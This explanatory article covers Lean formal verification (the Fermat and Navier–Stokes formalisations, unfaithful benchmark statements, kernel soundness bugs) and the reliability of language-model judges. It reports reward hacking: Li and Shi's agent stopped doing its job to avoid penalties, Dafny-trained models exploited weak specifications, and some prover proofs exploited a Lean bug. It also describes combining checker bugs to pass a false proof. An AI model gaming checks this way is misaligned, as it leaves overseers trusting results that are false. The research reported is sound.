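The proof itself also needs translating. Mathematicians leave out steps that their readers can fill in and cite earlier results without repeating the proofs, but a Lean proof must include every step. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long. The Lean version completed in 2026 has over 13 million lines, though many of them prove results that Wiles could cite.

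As a result, many correct arguments never reach Lean. Mathematicians accepted Wiles's proof in 1995, so a developer who relied on Lean alone would have waited 31 years for a verdict on it. In the Xena blog post *FLT* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London writes that he was 99.9% confident in the proof before the Lean version, and that most number theorists were completely certain. Lean rejects few correct and complete formal proofs, but it can't accept an informal proof until somebody translates it. The lack of a Lean version is therefore very weak evidence about whether a proof is correct.

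Other tasks can't be fully translated into Lean. No formal statement captures what makes an essay clear or persuasive. When Lean can check part of an answer, it is usually the part people were least worried about. Lean could check the arithmetic that turns a test result into a probability of disease, but it couldn't establish that the laboratory tested the right patient's blood. It could also confirm that a tax would raise a certain sum if people reacted in a certain way, but not that they would react that way.

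Li and Shi tried replacing a goal like this with rules that a program can check. They used a simulation of airline customer service, where success depended on judgments such as whether a customer was eligible for a refund, and penalised the model for breaking simple procedural rules, such as confirming before taking an action. Within a few rounds of training, the model was no longer doing the job because it had largely stopped taking the actions that carried a risk of penalty.

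### Programs with a specification

Lean can also check claims about software if somebody writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. For the counting program, the specification could be that, for every n, the output equals the number of whole numbers from 1 to n that are divisible by 3 or by 5. The faulty program passed tests at 5, 10 and 12, but it can't be proved correct because its output is wrong at n = 15. A proof establishes that a program meets the specification for every n, which no finite set of tests could do. This specification doesn't cover speed, though, so Lean would also accept a proof for a program that took a year to finish.

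A request to make a website more pleasant to use is harder to specify than the counting program. Training against a weak specification can also reward the wrong programs. Tan trained models on tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the average reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the models were exploiting gaps in the specifications instead of writing the intended programs. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the model revise its work in response to error messages, the pass rate on the remaining tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

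Tan also used Lean to guide a model without training it further. The system split a task into smaller goals and used Lean's error messages to revise its proofs. In a small pilot, this raised the share of tasks solved from 46.2% to 69.2%. Early results were weak on Dalek-Bench, which uses proofs from a real cryptography library.

Published projects often need three to ten lines of proof for each line of code, so developers have mostly verified small components where errors can do serious harm, such as compilers and cryptography. Even then, the proof may apply to a model of the software rather than the code that runs. Amazon Web Services has a Lean specification of Cedar, its language for writing rules about who may access what, and tests the production version, written in Rust, against it. The link between the proofs and the program customers use therefore depends partly on testing.

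### What checking costs

Lean checks the three-line theorem almost instantly, but training a model can require millions of checks. In Li and Shi's experiments, the graphics processor (GPU) running the model produced a proof step in milliseconds, then sat idle for seconds while Lean checked it on an ordinary processor, so the GPU was busy less than a tenth of the time.

Li and Shi attribute the wait to the kernel, though running tactics probably took some of that time. They say the problem depends on the workload, and recommend running many checkers in parallel for each GPU. Their models were fairly small and submitted proofs one step at a time. A large model that reasons for an hour before submitting a complete proof would leave its GPU idle for a much smaller share of the time.

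A proof can also be slow to check because it is very large. Buzzard found that the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took nearly 20 times as long to compile as mathlib on a machine with 96 processor cores. Writing the proof must have taken far more computation than compiling it. The Russian news article *Claude формализовал доказательство Великой теоремы Ферма за 11 дней* (2026) reports that it took about 6 billion output tokens in total, or some 200,000 for each intermediate theorem in the final version.

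### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. On September 4, 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced that Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude had translated a known proof, based on a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument.

Buzzard was well placed to check the claim because he leads a separate project to formalise a more modern proof. He compiled Anthropic's code and ran Comparator, a tool that checks that a submitted proof proves a trusted version of the statement without extra axioms. He reports on Xena that the proof passed. The new argument covers only prime exponents from 17 up, but an earlier Lean proof by other mathematicians already covered the smaller odd primes. The existence of the formal proof is therefore well confirmed.

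The account of how Claude produced the proof comes from Anthropic, which says the model worked largely autonomously for 11 days. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* adds that people gave occasional high-level guidance, and that earlier, unsuccessful attempts supplied about 7% of the proof's substantive lines. The 11 days may therefore not include all the work. Buzzard, who received £1 million for a five-year project, wonders whether Anthropic spent more.

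Buzzard says mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from the result. He is excited by the prospect of models formalising new research as it appears, which would make refereeing less painful and expose papers that rely on results nobody has written down.

### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, claims that it can, and includes a written proof and a Lean version. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI says the proof establishes statements C and D in the institute's formulation, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*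 (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and that GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours formalising and verifying it.

At the time of the announcement, neither independent mathematicians nor the Clay Institute had confirmed the result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. By September 22, the mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct. Their judgment is strong support, but it is not the institute's formal acceptance. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

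The Lean version makes the result easier to trust, because a skeptic can concentrate on the formal statement and its definitions instead of all 166 pages of the paper. The paper is still no easier to learn from, and James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof.

On October 6, OpenAI released many more results from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems in an evaluation, which produced the 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI has published Lean versions of many of the proofs and promises more.

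It also warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors. The collection includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that many of the results have not been independently verified, and that the group of mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed them. Other mathematicians can check the results that have Lean proofs by running the check themselves and studying the formal statement. The remaining manuscripts need human referees. Bailey's (2026) *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* notes that referees spent months on Wiles's 129 pages.

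## What a checked proof leaves unproved

When Lean accepts a proof, its kernel has confirmed that the proof establishes one particular formal statement. A claim such as "the model solved 80% of the problems in Lean" depends on a good deal more. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, divide the work into five steps:

1. Somebody states a problem in ordinary language.
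2. A person or a model translates it into a Lean statement.
3. A model writes a proof of that statement.
4. The kernel checks the proof.
5. A program counts the accepted proofs and reports a score.

The kernel's guarantee covers only the fourth step. The problem may be wrong before any work in Lean begins. ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems, includes a formula for the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, but two of the formula's variables are swapped. It gives x = 2 and y = 5 as a solution, although these values make the left side 28 and the right side 40.

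Most defects arise in the second step, where the Lean statement can fail to express the informal problem's meaning. Researchers call a statement faithful if it expresses that meaning.

### Three versions of the Extreme Value Theorem

By the Extreme Value Theorem, every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the number line, a compact set is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1, including both ends. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem for a function f on a set K, all of which compile.

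| Version | Assumptions | Conclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | K is compact and nonempty, f is continuous on K | ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x | faithful |
| B | K is compact, f is continuous on K | same as A | false if K is empty |
| C | same as A | ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x | trivially true |

The conclusion of version A is that K contains a point x where f is at least as large as at every other point y, so f has a maximum on K. Version C swaps "there is an x" and "for every y", so it requires only that for every y there is some x where f is at least as large as at y. This is true for any function on any set, because x can be y itself. It is true even for 1/x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, which has no maximum because it grows without limit near zero. A model could prove version C in a line or two, and the kernel would be right to accept the proof.

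Version B is false because an empty set contains no point x. A working kernel will never accept a proof of it, so the mistake shows up as a failure to find a proof, and a developer may blame the prover. Yet B is the more literal translation. The English sentence omits the assumption that the set is nonempty because mathematicians take it for granted. The faithful version adds that assumption, so a translator has to know what the author meant.

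Lean's arithmetic conventions can also change the meaning of a formula that looks correct. In the natural numbers, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0, because subtraction there must return a natural number and −1 isn't one. Lean also returns 0 for division by zero and for the square root of a negative real number. These conventions spare the author of a proof from constantly showing that an expression has a value.

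FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, contains an example that can be worked through by hand. The problem compares two sets, where a and b can be any positive whole number:

- M contains the numbers a² + 1, which are 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on.
- N contains the numbers b² − 4b + 5, which are 2, 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on.

Everything in M is also in N, and N also contains 1, so M lies strictly inside N, which is the theorem. But the Lean version uses natural numbers. When b is 1, 2 or 3, b² − 4b is negative, so Lean replaces it with 0 and the formula gives 5. N then lacks 1 and 2 and lies strictly inside M, so the translated theorem is false. Declaring the numbers as integers would have avoided this.

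### Defects in the benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for traps of this kind. They ran the programs on five widely used benchmarks and their forks (modified copies released by other groups), for a total of 13 versions and 10,318 problems, counting repeats. The programs produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which come with a certificate that a machine can check.

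Some certificates are counterexamples, numbers that make the statement false. Others show that a statement's assumptions contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so such a theorem is easy to prove but applies to nothing. CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, once included a problem about an infinite word that repeats every N letters and at no shorter interval. Its formal translation ruled out every interval below N, including zero. Every word matches itself after a shift of zero letters, so no word satisfied the assumptions.

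A single statement can trigger several warnings, and many warnings are harmless, so 4,833 warnings across 10,318 statements don't mean that nearly half of the statements are faulty. For example, a denominator may never be zero for a reason that the program didn't detect. When a language model reviewed the warnings for ProverBench, it dismissed 35% of them. One defect can also count several times, because seven of the 13 versions are editions of miniF2F, a collection of 488 competition problems, and two of those editions contain the same statements.

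The certified findings are more reliable but very unevenly spread. ProverBench accounts for 208 of the 398, and most of those seem to come from one practice, declaring axioms in the problem files, which a prover can then cite instead of proving anything. The total could also undercount unfaithful statements, because these programs search for suspicious patterns and version C of the Extreme Value Theorem contains none.

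Defects in the statements can lower a prover's score. The researchers picked 20 statements with certified faults that made them unprovable, and two provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, DeepSeek-Prover solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two.

A translation that leaves out part of a problem is usually easier to prove, which raises the score. One problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad requires proving an inequality and finding when its two sides are equal, but several editions of miniF2F include only the inequality. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested provers on a corrected edition of ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, repairing the weakened statements lowered the pass rates.

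Impossible and trivial problems can offset each other in a benchmark score. Suppose that 10 of 100 problems are impossible as written and 10 are trivial. A prover that can solve half of the sound problems scores 40 + 10 = 50, the same as on a clean benchmark. But one that can solve 90% of them scores 82 instead of 90, and one that can solve 10% scores 18 instead of 10. The average score can therefore look normal even though the gap between strong and weak provers has shrunk. Papers often don't specify which edition of a benchmark they used, so two scores on "miniF2F" may refer to different statements.

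Weak translations also cause problems outside benchmarks. Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, proved a Lean version of Problem 124 from a collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the Lean statement was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. A surprisingly short proof of a hard problem is therefore a good reason to reread the formal statement.

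Benchmark builders can easily prevent some of these faults. By default, Lean may treat an undeclared symbol as a new variable, so a typo can change the theorem without anyone noticing. With this setting turned off, a file containing such a typo fails to compile. The placeholder "sorry" is also risky in a problem file, because later code can use the unproved statement as if it were proved. Lean has another keyword that states a theorem without letting later code use it.

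### How often machine translations are faithful

Models now do much of the translating. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on 227 statements from university textbooks. The best was an agent running GPT-5.2 that could search for definitions and try its code in Lean. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two language-model judges, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, both accepted the translation as faithful for only 57.7% of the statements.

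Three people then reviewed all 67 compiling translations that the judges had rejected, and a majority agreed that 54 were wrong. An expert also checked 70 translations that both judges had accepted and found three errors. These figures suggest that about three in ten of the agent's compiling translations were unfaithful.

One of the 54 concerned square matrices. The textbook statement is that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib assigns the zero matrix as the inverse of any matrix that has none. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity. The three reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

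With access to Lean's error messages, GPT-5.2 produced many more translations that compiled, but the judges rejected a larger share of them as unfaithful. Without tools, 54 translations compiled and the judges rejected nine (17%). When the model could run Lean and read the errors, 203 compiled and the judges rejected 76 (37%). The model can fix a compile error by changing what the code means, which can make the translation unfaithful.

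Newer models do far better. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translate the same statements, with no tools and one attempt per statement. More than 94% of each model's translations compiled. GPT-5.2, this time the only judge, accepted 83% of the statements for each model, compared with 21% for its own one-attempt translations. It rejected 54 of the newer models' translations that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed those rejections and attributed only four to translation errors and most of the rest to mistakes by GPT-5.2.

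This is encouraging but not conclusive. Opus reviewed some of its own work, and the same review procedure had missed about one in six of the errors people had found earlier. The textbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Nobody checked the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so those could contain errors too.

### Checking the translation automatically

Human reviews of the agent's work let us estimate the two-judge check's error rates. Among translations that compiled, the check accepted about 91% of the faithful ones (the TPR) and about 9% of the unfaithful ones (the FPR). In a separate set of translations by Aristotle, only six of those that compiled were unfaithful, and the judges accepted two of them. Six is too few for a reliable rate, and the human reviewers disagreed about one of the two.

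A judge's rejections also become less informative as the translator improves. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones, then

- 79% of its rejections are real errors if the translator is wrong 30% of the time;
- 8% are real errors if the translator is wrong 1% of the time.

By the resampling formula, an acceptance is weak evidence that an answer is right when right answers are rare. For the same reason, a rejection is weak evidence of an error when errors are rare. A developer who discards everything that GPT-5.2 rejects would mostly be throwing away good translations by the newer models.

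The way the question is asked also matters. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a statement contained a specific type of error, one type at a time. It found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct. The flags are useful for deciding what a person should read first, but a benchmark builder couldn't safely delete every flagged statement.

If a trusted Lean version of the statement already exists, a program can compare the new version with it by trying to prove that each implies the other. This test wrongly accepts unrelated statements when both can be proved. For example, Mathlib contains proofs that 5 is prime and that the square root of 2 is irrational, so each of these statements logically implies the other. A stronger prover makes the problem worse because it can prove more statements outright.

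*SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) compares a translation with a trusted version, allowing only steps that turn one statement into the other, such as rearranging a statement or replacing a phrase with one that mathlib identifies with it. On a standard test set, its search accepted 65.6% of the equivalent pairs and none of the 934 pairs that weren't equivalent. When a language model wrote the proofs and a program checked every step against the same rules, the method accepted 81.1% of the equivalent pairs, still with no false positives. But a translation that copies a mistake in the trusted version will pass, and for a new problem there is usually no trusted version.

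#### Translators that repair false claims

Developers may also want to use Lean to check a model's informal reasoning step by step. The translator that puts each step into Lean then has to preserve any mistakes. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from correct solutions and had a language model alter each one to make it false. They gave both versions to eight translators and used a prover to find out which of the resulting Lean statements were true.

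All four translators trained specifically for Lean often turned a false step into a true statement. One false step contained the equation 3ˣ = 5, which has a real solution. The translator Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the assumptions became contradictory and the false conclusion followed. The kernel would accept a proof of this statement, and the developer would think the step was sound.

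Goedel, the specialised translator that was best at preserving correct steps, was also the most likely to repair false ones. Cornish and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training translators to produce statements that a prover can prove. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, were much less likely to repair false steps.

A translator who adds "nonempty" to the Extreme Value Theorem also departs from the literal wording and ends up with something provable. That repair makes the translation faithful because whoever stated the theorem meant a nonempty set, whereas whoever wrote the false step meant the false claim.

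### Specifications that certify the wrong program

A proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is right. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audits CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming tasks adapted from HumanEval. Each task has a human-written reference specification in Lean, and a model must write a program and prove that it meets that specification.

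The audit used agents running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, and concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. The researchers who built CLEVER reviewed every finding and accepted them all, which is strong support because they had some reason to defend their work. An earlier study that tested the specifications automatically had flagged only 18 tasks.

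In 48 cases, the fault was a mistake in writing Lean, most often "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". In the counting problem, a specification might require that if n is at least 1, then the output equals the number of multiples of 3 or 5 up to n. With "and" in place of "if", it requires both that n is at least 1 and that the output is correct. No program can meet that requirement, because it is false for n = 0 whatever the program returns. In 21 other cases, the specification was based on a misreading of the English description.

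The models often found a proof even when the specification was faulty. Claude proved a program correct for 104 of the 161 tasks, but 34 of those proofs used a flawed reference specification. Such proofs were more common when the fault weakened the specification. The kernel correctly accepted them, but a program that behaved differently might have met the same specification.

CLEVER also tests whether a model can write the specification itself, by requiring a proof that the model's version is equivalent to the reference. For 13 tasks with a sound reference, every specification the models produced differed from the reference but was also a defensible reading of the description. They differed most often on unusual inputs, such as a negative number given to the counting program. The test rejects these specifications. It can also accept worthless ones, because any two specifications that no program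 can meet are equivalent. Claude proved two such equivalences.

Sosso and colleagues recommend testing a specification before proving programs against it, and writing descriptions that can be read only one way. Such descriptions are hard to write because their writers don't know which ambiguities a reader will find.

### When the checking itself fails

All the errors so far can occur with a perfect kernel. But sometimes Lean reports success for a proof that it should have rejected.

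At least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were invalid, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. Lean versions before 4.20.0 had a bug in the software around the kernel. Under certain conditions, Lean dropped a theorem without sending it to the kernel or showing an error, so the proof appeared to pass. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that earns reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim, and they don't show whether training had rewarded use of the bug or the model had used it by chance.

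A program that scores proofs should therefore not count a proof as correct just because Lean reports no error. It can run Lean's command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on. For these three proofs, that command would have failed because Lean had never added the theorem.

A bug in the kernel is more serious because it can let the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. Lean's developers fixed two such soundness bugs in July 2026.

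Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on July 22. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it. A Lean file may contain programs that run in this way while Lean processes the file. The bug added no new danger, because such programs already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

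The second produced a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds 1 when it is odd. Nobody has proved or refuted it in nearly a century. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance and that contained no "sorry". According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction on July 28 and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released a corrected version of Lean the same day.

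Running more checks would not have helped at the time. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug was exploitable even with Comparator, the tool that Buzzard later used on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic, points out that nanoda, an independently written checker, had also accepted the disproof. Kumar's file exploited both the kernel's bug and a different bug in nanoda that its developers had only just fixed.

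People caught the error because they looked at the proof. The LessWrong post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* says that Kumar had found the bug and used the disproof playfully to launch his company, and that anyone who reviewed the file, including Claude, could see it was cheating. A disproof of a famous conjecture attracts attention, but far fewer people would examine one lemma among the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof. The post's author predicts that within a year a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers, though an acquaintance disputes this.

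The one-hour fix shows how quickly the developers can repair a known bug, but not how long the bug had been in the kernel.

### Remedies and what they leave open

The simplest safeguard is to list the axioms a theorem depends on. The list shows any "sorry" or added axiom, and whether the proof used a tactic that compiles a calculation and accepts the result unchecked. If it did, the whole compiler also has to be correct. Compiler bugs have led Lean to accept proofs of contradictions, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks forbid or restrict the tactic. But the list doesn't expose a proof that exploits a bug in the kernel, because such a proof needs no extra axiom.

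Comparator protects against malicious programs like those in the Hulin case because the final check runs in a separate process from the submitted code. But it still relies on a kernel, and according to the release notes in The Lean Language Reference, some of the recent bugs affect Comparator too, unless the user also runs an external checker such as nanoda.

Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes a second checker, written in Lean itself, that can recheck all of mathlib and takes only 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Suppose that each of two kernels wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a thousand. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million. That assumption is reasonable for honest mistakes, since a proof that happens to trigger a bug in one kernel will rarely trigger a different bug in another. It fails against somebody who looks for a bug in each kernel and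 combines them, as Kumar did. A model could learn to do the same in training if it were rewarded only for accepted proofs.

Another approach is to prove that the checker is correct. Carneiro's project is doing this for parts of Lean's kernel, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that the work had already exposed one soundness bug, since fixed. Kumar's company uses Candle, a checker with such a proof. The proof greatly reduces the code that people have to trust, but somebody still has to check the proof itself and confirm that its specification describes the right logic.

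None of these remedies would reject version C of the Extreme Value Theorem. Its proof needs no suspicious axiom, and every correct kernel would accept it. If version C were the trusted statement, Comparator would confirm that the proof matches it. A person who knows the subject has to read the statement and every definition it uses, which is more work for the Navier–Stokes result than for Fermat's Last Theorem.

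## Language models as judges

Most requests to a language model come without an answer key, a test suite or a formal statement, and people can read only a small share of the answers. Developers therefore often use a second language model to check the first one's answers. This judge has no fixed rules to apply, so its error rate varies with the question, how it judges and which model wrote the answer.

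### Five kinds of judge

Suppose a judge has to mark the careless solution to the counting problem, which counts the multiples of 15 twice and gives 53 as the answer. Developers can build the judge in several ways.

| Judge | What goes in | What comes out | Training as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | instructions, question, answer | a verdict or mark, often with comments | none |
| Reward model | question, answer | one number | pairs of answers, one preferred to the other |
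| Generative verifier | question, answer | written reasoning, then a verdict | sample critiques, or reinforcement learning |
| Process reward model | question, solution split into steps | a score for each step | steps labelled right or wrong |
| Rubric judge | question, answer, list of criteria | a verdict on each criterion, combined into a score | often none |

A prompted judge is an ordinary chat model given instructions such as "decide whether this solution is correct". A developer can move it to a new task by rewriting the instructions. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) reports that such judges often do worse on reasoning problems than models trained to check answers.

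To build a reward model, developers take a language model and replace the part that picks the next word with one that outputs a number. They then show it pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the better one. As Razin and colleagues describe, training usually treats the difference between the two scores as a prediction of which answer is better:

P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))).

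If the solution ending in 47 scores 2 and the one ending in 53 scores 1, the reward model gives the first a 73% chance of being the better one. Training pushes the scores apart, and a difference of 3 would raise the chance to 95%. These probabilities depend only on score differences between answers to the same question, so adding 10 to every score for one question would not change them. A reward model can therefore rank answers well even if a score of 2 means "probably right" on one question and "probably wrong" on another, so using one acceptance threshold for all questions is risky.

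A generative verifier writes out its check before it gives a verdict. It might list the multiples of 15, notice that the solution counted them twice, and conclude "Incorrect". A developer who needs a score can use the probability that the model assigns to the word "Yes". V and colleagues describe training on critiques written by other models, after discarding those that reached the wrong verdict. This filter has the same weakness as judging a solution by its final answer, because a critique can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. V and colleagues warn that a verifier trained this way can learn to rely on misleading patterns.

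A process reward model scores each step. In the careless solution, the steps that find 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5 are right, and the step that adds them to get 53 is wrong. The scores might be 0.97, 0.96 and 0.08, and the developer could take the lowest as the score for the whole solution. Labelling the steps is the difficult part, because people do it slowly and make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a widely used collection, are wrong.

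Developers can also label steps automatically by having a model continue the solution several times from each step. If any continuation reaches the known answer, they label the step correct. But the model may fix an earlier mistake as it continues, so a wrong step gets labeled correct. It may also fail to finish a hard problem from a correct step, which then gets labeled wrong.

#### Scoring with a rubric

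A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for one task or question. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin. An expert or another model might write a rubric that gives an answer 5 points for warning of bleeding, 3 for telling the user to consult a doctor or pharmacist, and 2 for mentioning an alternative painkiller. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. An answer that meets only the first two scores 8 out of 10.

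In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues proposed using such scores as training rewards for work with no single correct answer. The narrow questions make the judge's job easier and show a developer where an answer lost points. Like a test suite, though, a rubric covers only what its author thought of. An answer that met all three criteria but also recommended a dangerous dose of the alternative painkiller would still get full marks. Gupta and Joshi point out that a rubric score can be wrong either because the judge misapplied a criterion or because the criteria themselves were wrong.

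### Judging with the answer at hand

Some judges are also given a reference answer. If the reference is 47, the judge only has to compare it with the answer of 53. Without a reference, the judge has to find the double counting or solve the problem itself.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for the easier task. Its standard set has 1,000 questions from mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one right and one wrong answer that at least two people checked. The hard set has 1,000 answers on which five language models split three to two.

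| Judge | Accuracy, standard set | Accuracy, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rule-based matcher) | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.8% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.2% | 86.6% |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 90.0% | 84.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |

On the standard set, good general models misjudge about one answer in 20. They are most useful where matchers fail. Math-Verify, one such matcher, judged 85.6% of numerical answers correctly but only 51.6% of answers in words, barely better than chance.

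In the hard set, 709 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would score 70.9%. GPT-4o's 72.6% is therefore a poor result. Math-Verify does better here than on the standard set, probably because it rejects so many answers. CompassVerifier-3B, a small model trained to compare answers with references, beat GPT-4o by 12 points. Yan and colleagues noticed that larger models were more likely to accept wrong answers, which they say is why most of the disputed answers were wrong.

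### Accepting too much or too little

Language-model judges tend to accept too many answers, and rule-based matchers too few. For example, Gupta and Joshi report that the language-model verifier in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based matcher rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones.

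But some learned verifiers are strict. Gupta and Joshi also report on AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Its Youden's index (TPR minus FPR) is 0.59, fairly close to the first verifier's 0.50, but the two would perform very differently in resampling. For a problem that the generator solves once in ten attempts, 22% of the answers accepted by the first verifier would be right, after about 3 draws on average. With the reward model, 77% would be right, after about 13 draws.

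The reward model's advantage may be smaller in practice because the wrong answers in its test were artificially corrupted, which can make them easier to spot than a generator's own mistakes.

### What makes an answer hard to judge

Zhou and colleagues had each of 15 models judge the answers of all 15, without reference answers. They found that a problem's difficulty mainly affected whether the judges recognised right answers. Gupta and Joshi quote the study's rates of false negatives (right answers judged wrong) as 0.6% on the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% on the hardest.

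The judges' written reasoning suggests why. They often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, so when they got a hard problem wrong, they rejected correct answers that differed from their own. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections involved this kind of mistake. The judges' ability to catch wrong answers was not clearly related to difficulty.

The strength of the generator mattered much more for catching wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Zhou and colleagues compared the generators on problems that all of them sometimes got wrong, so the stronger model's errors did not simply come from harder problems. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern.

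Weak generators often contradict themselves or make other mistakes that are easy to spot. A strong generator that overlooks a case at the start will usually reason consistently from there, so its solution looks sound. Faulty answer keys may also explain part of the fall in how often judges catch errors as generators get stronger. If the key is wrong, a strong generator's correct answer counts as an error, and a judge that accepts it appears to be mistaken. Such cases would make up a larger share of a strong generator's supposed errors than of a weak one's.

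Models that were better at solving problems were generally better judges, but the benefit depended on difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, the judges' accuracy rose almost linearly with their ability to solve them. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. On hard language and logic problems, the judges did worse than guessing. When the model generating answers was strong, filtering its answers with GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points.

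#### Supervising a stronger model

These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to supervise a stronger model with a weaker one. Suppose the weak generator is right 40% of the time and the strong one 80%, and the judge accepts every right answer. With the detection rates above, keeping only the accepted answers raises the weak generator's accuracy from 40% to 68%, but the strong one's only from 80% to 83%.

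The rejection rates would also mislead the developer about the improvement. The judge would reject 41% of the weak generator's answers and 3% of the strong one's. A developer who saw only those rates might conclude that mistakes had almost disappeared, even though one in five of the strong generator's answers was still wrong.

The models in this study are old, and a current judge would catch more of Qwen3-32B's mistakes. But current judges have to check the output of current generators, and Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with reasoning models and with a 235-billion-parameter model.

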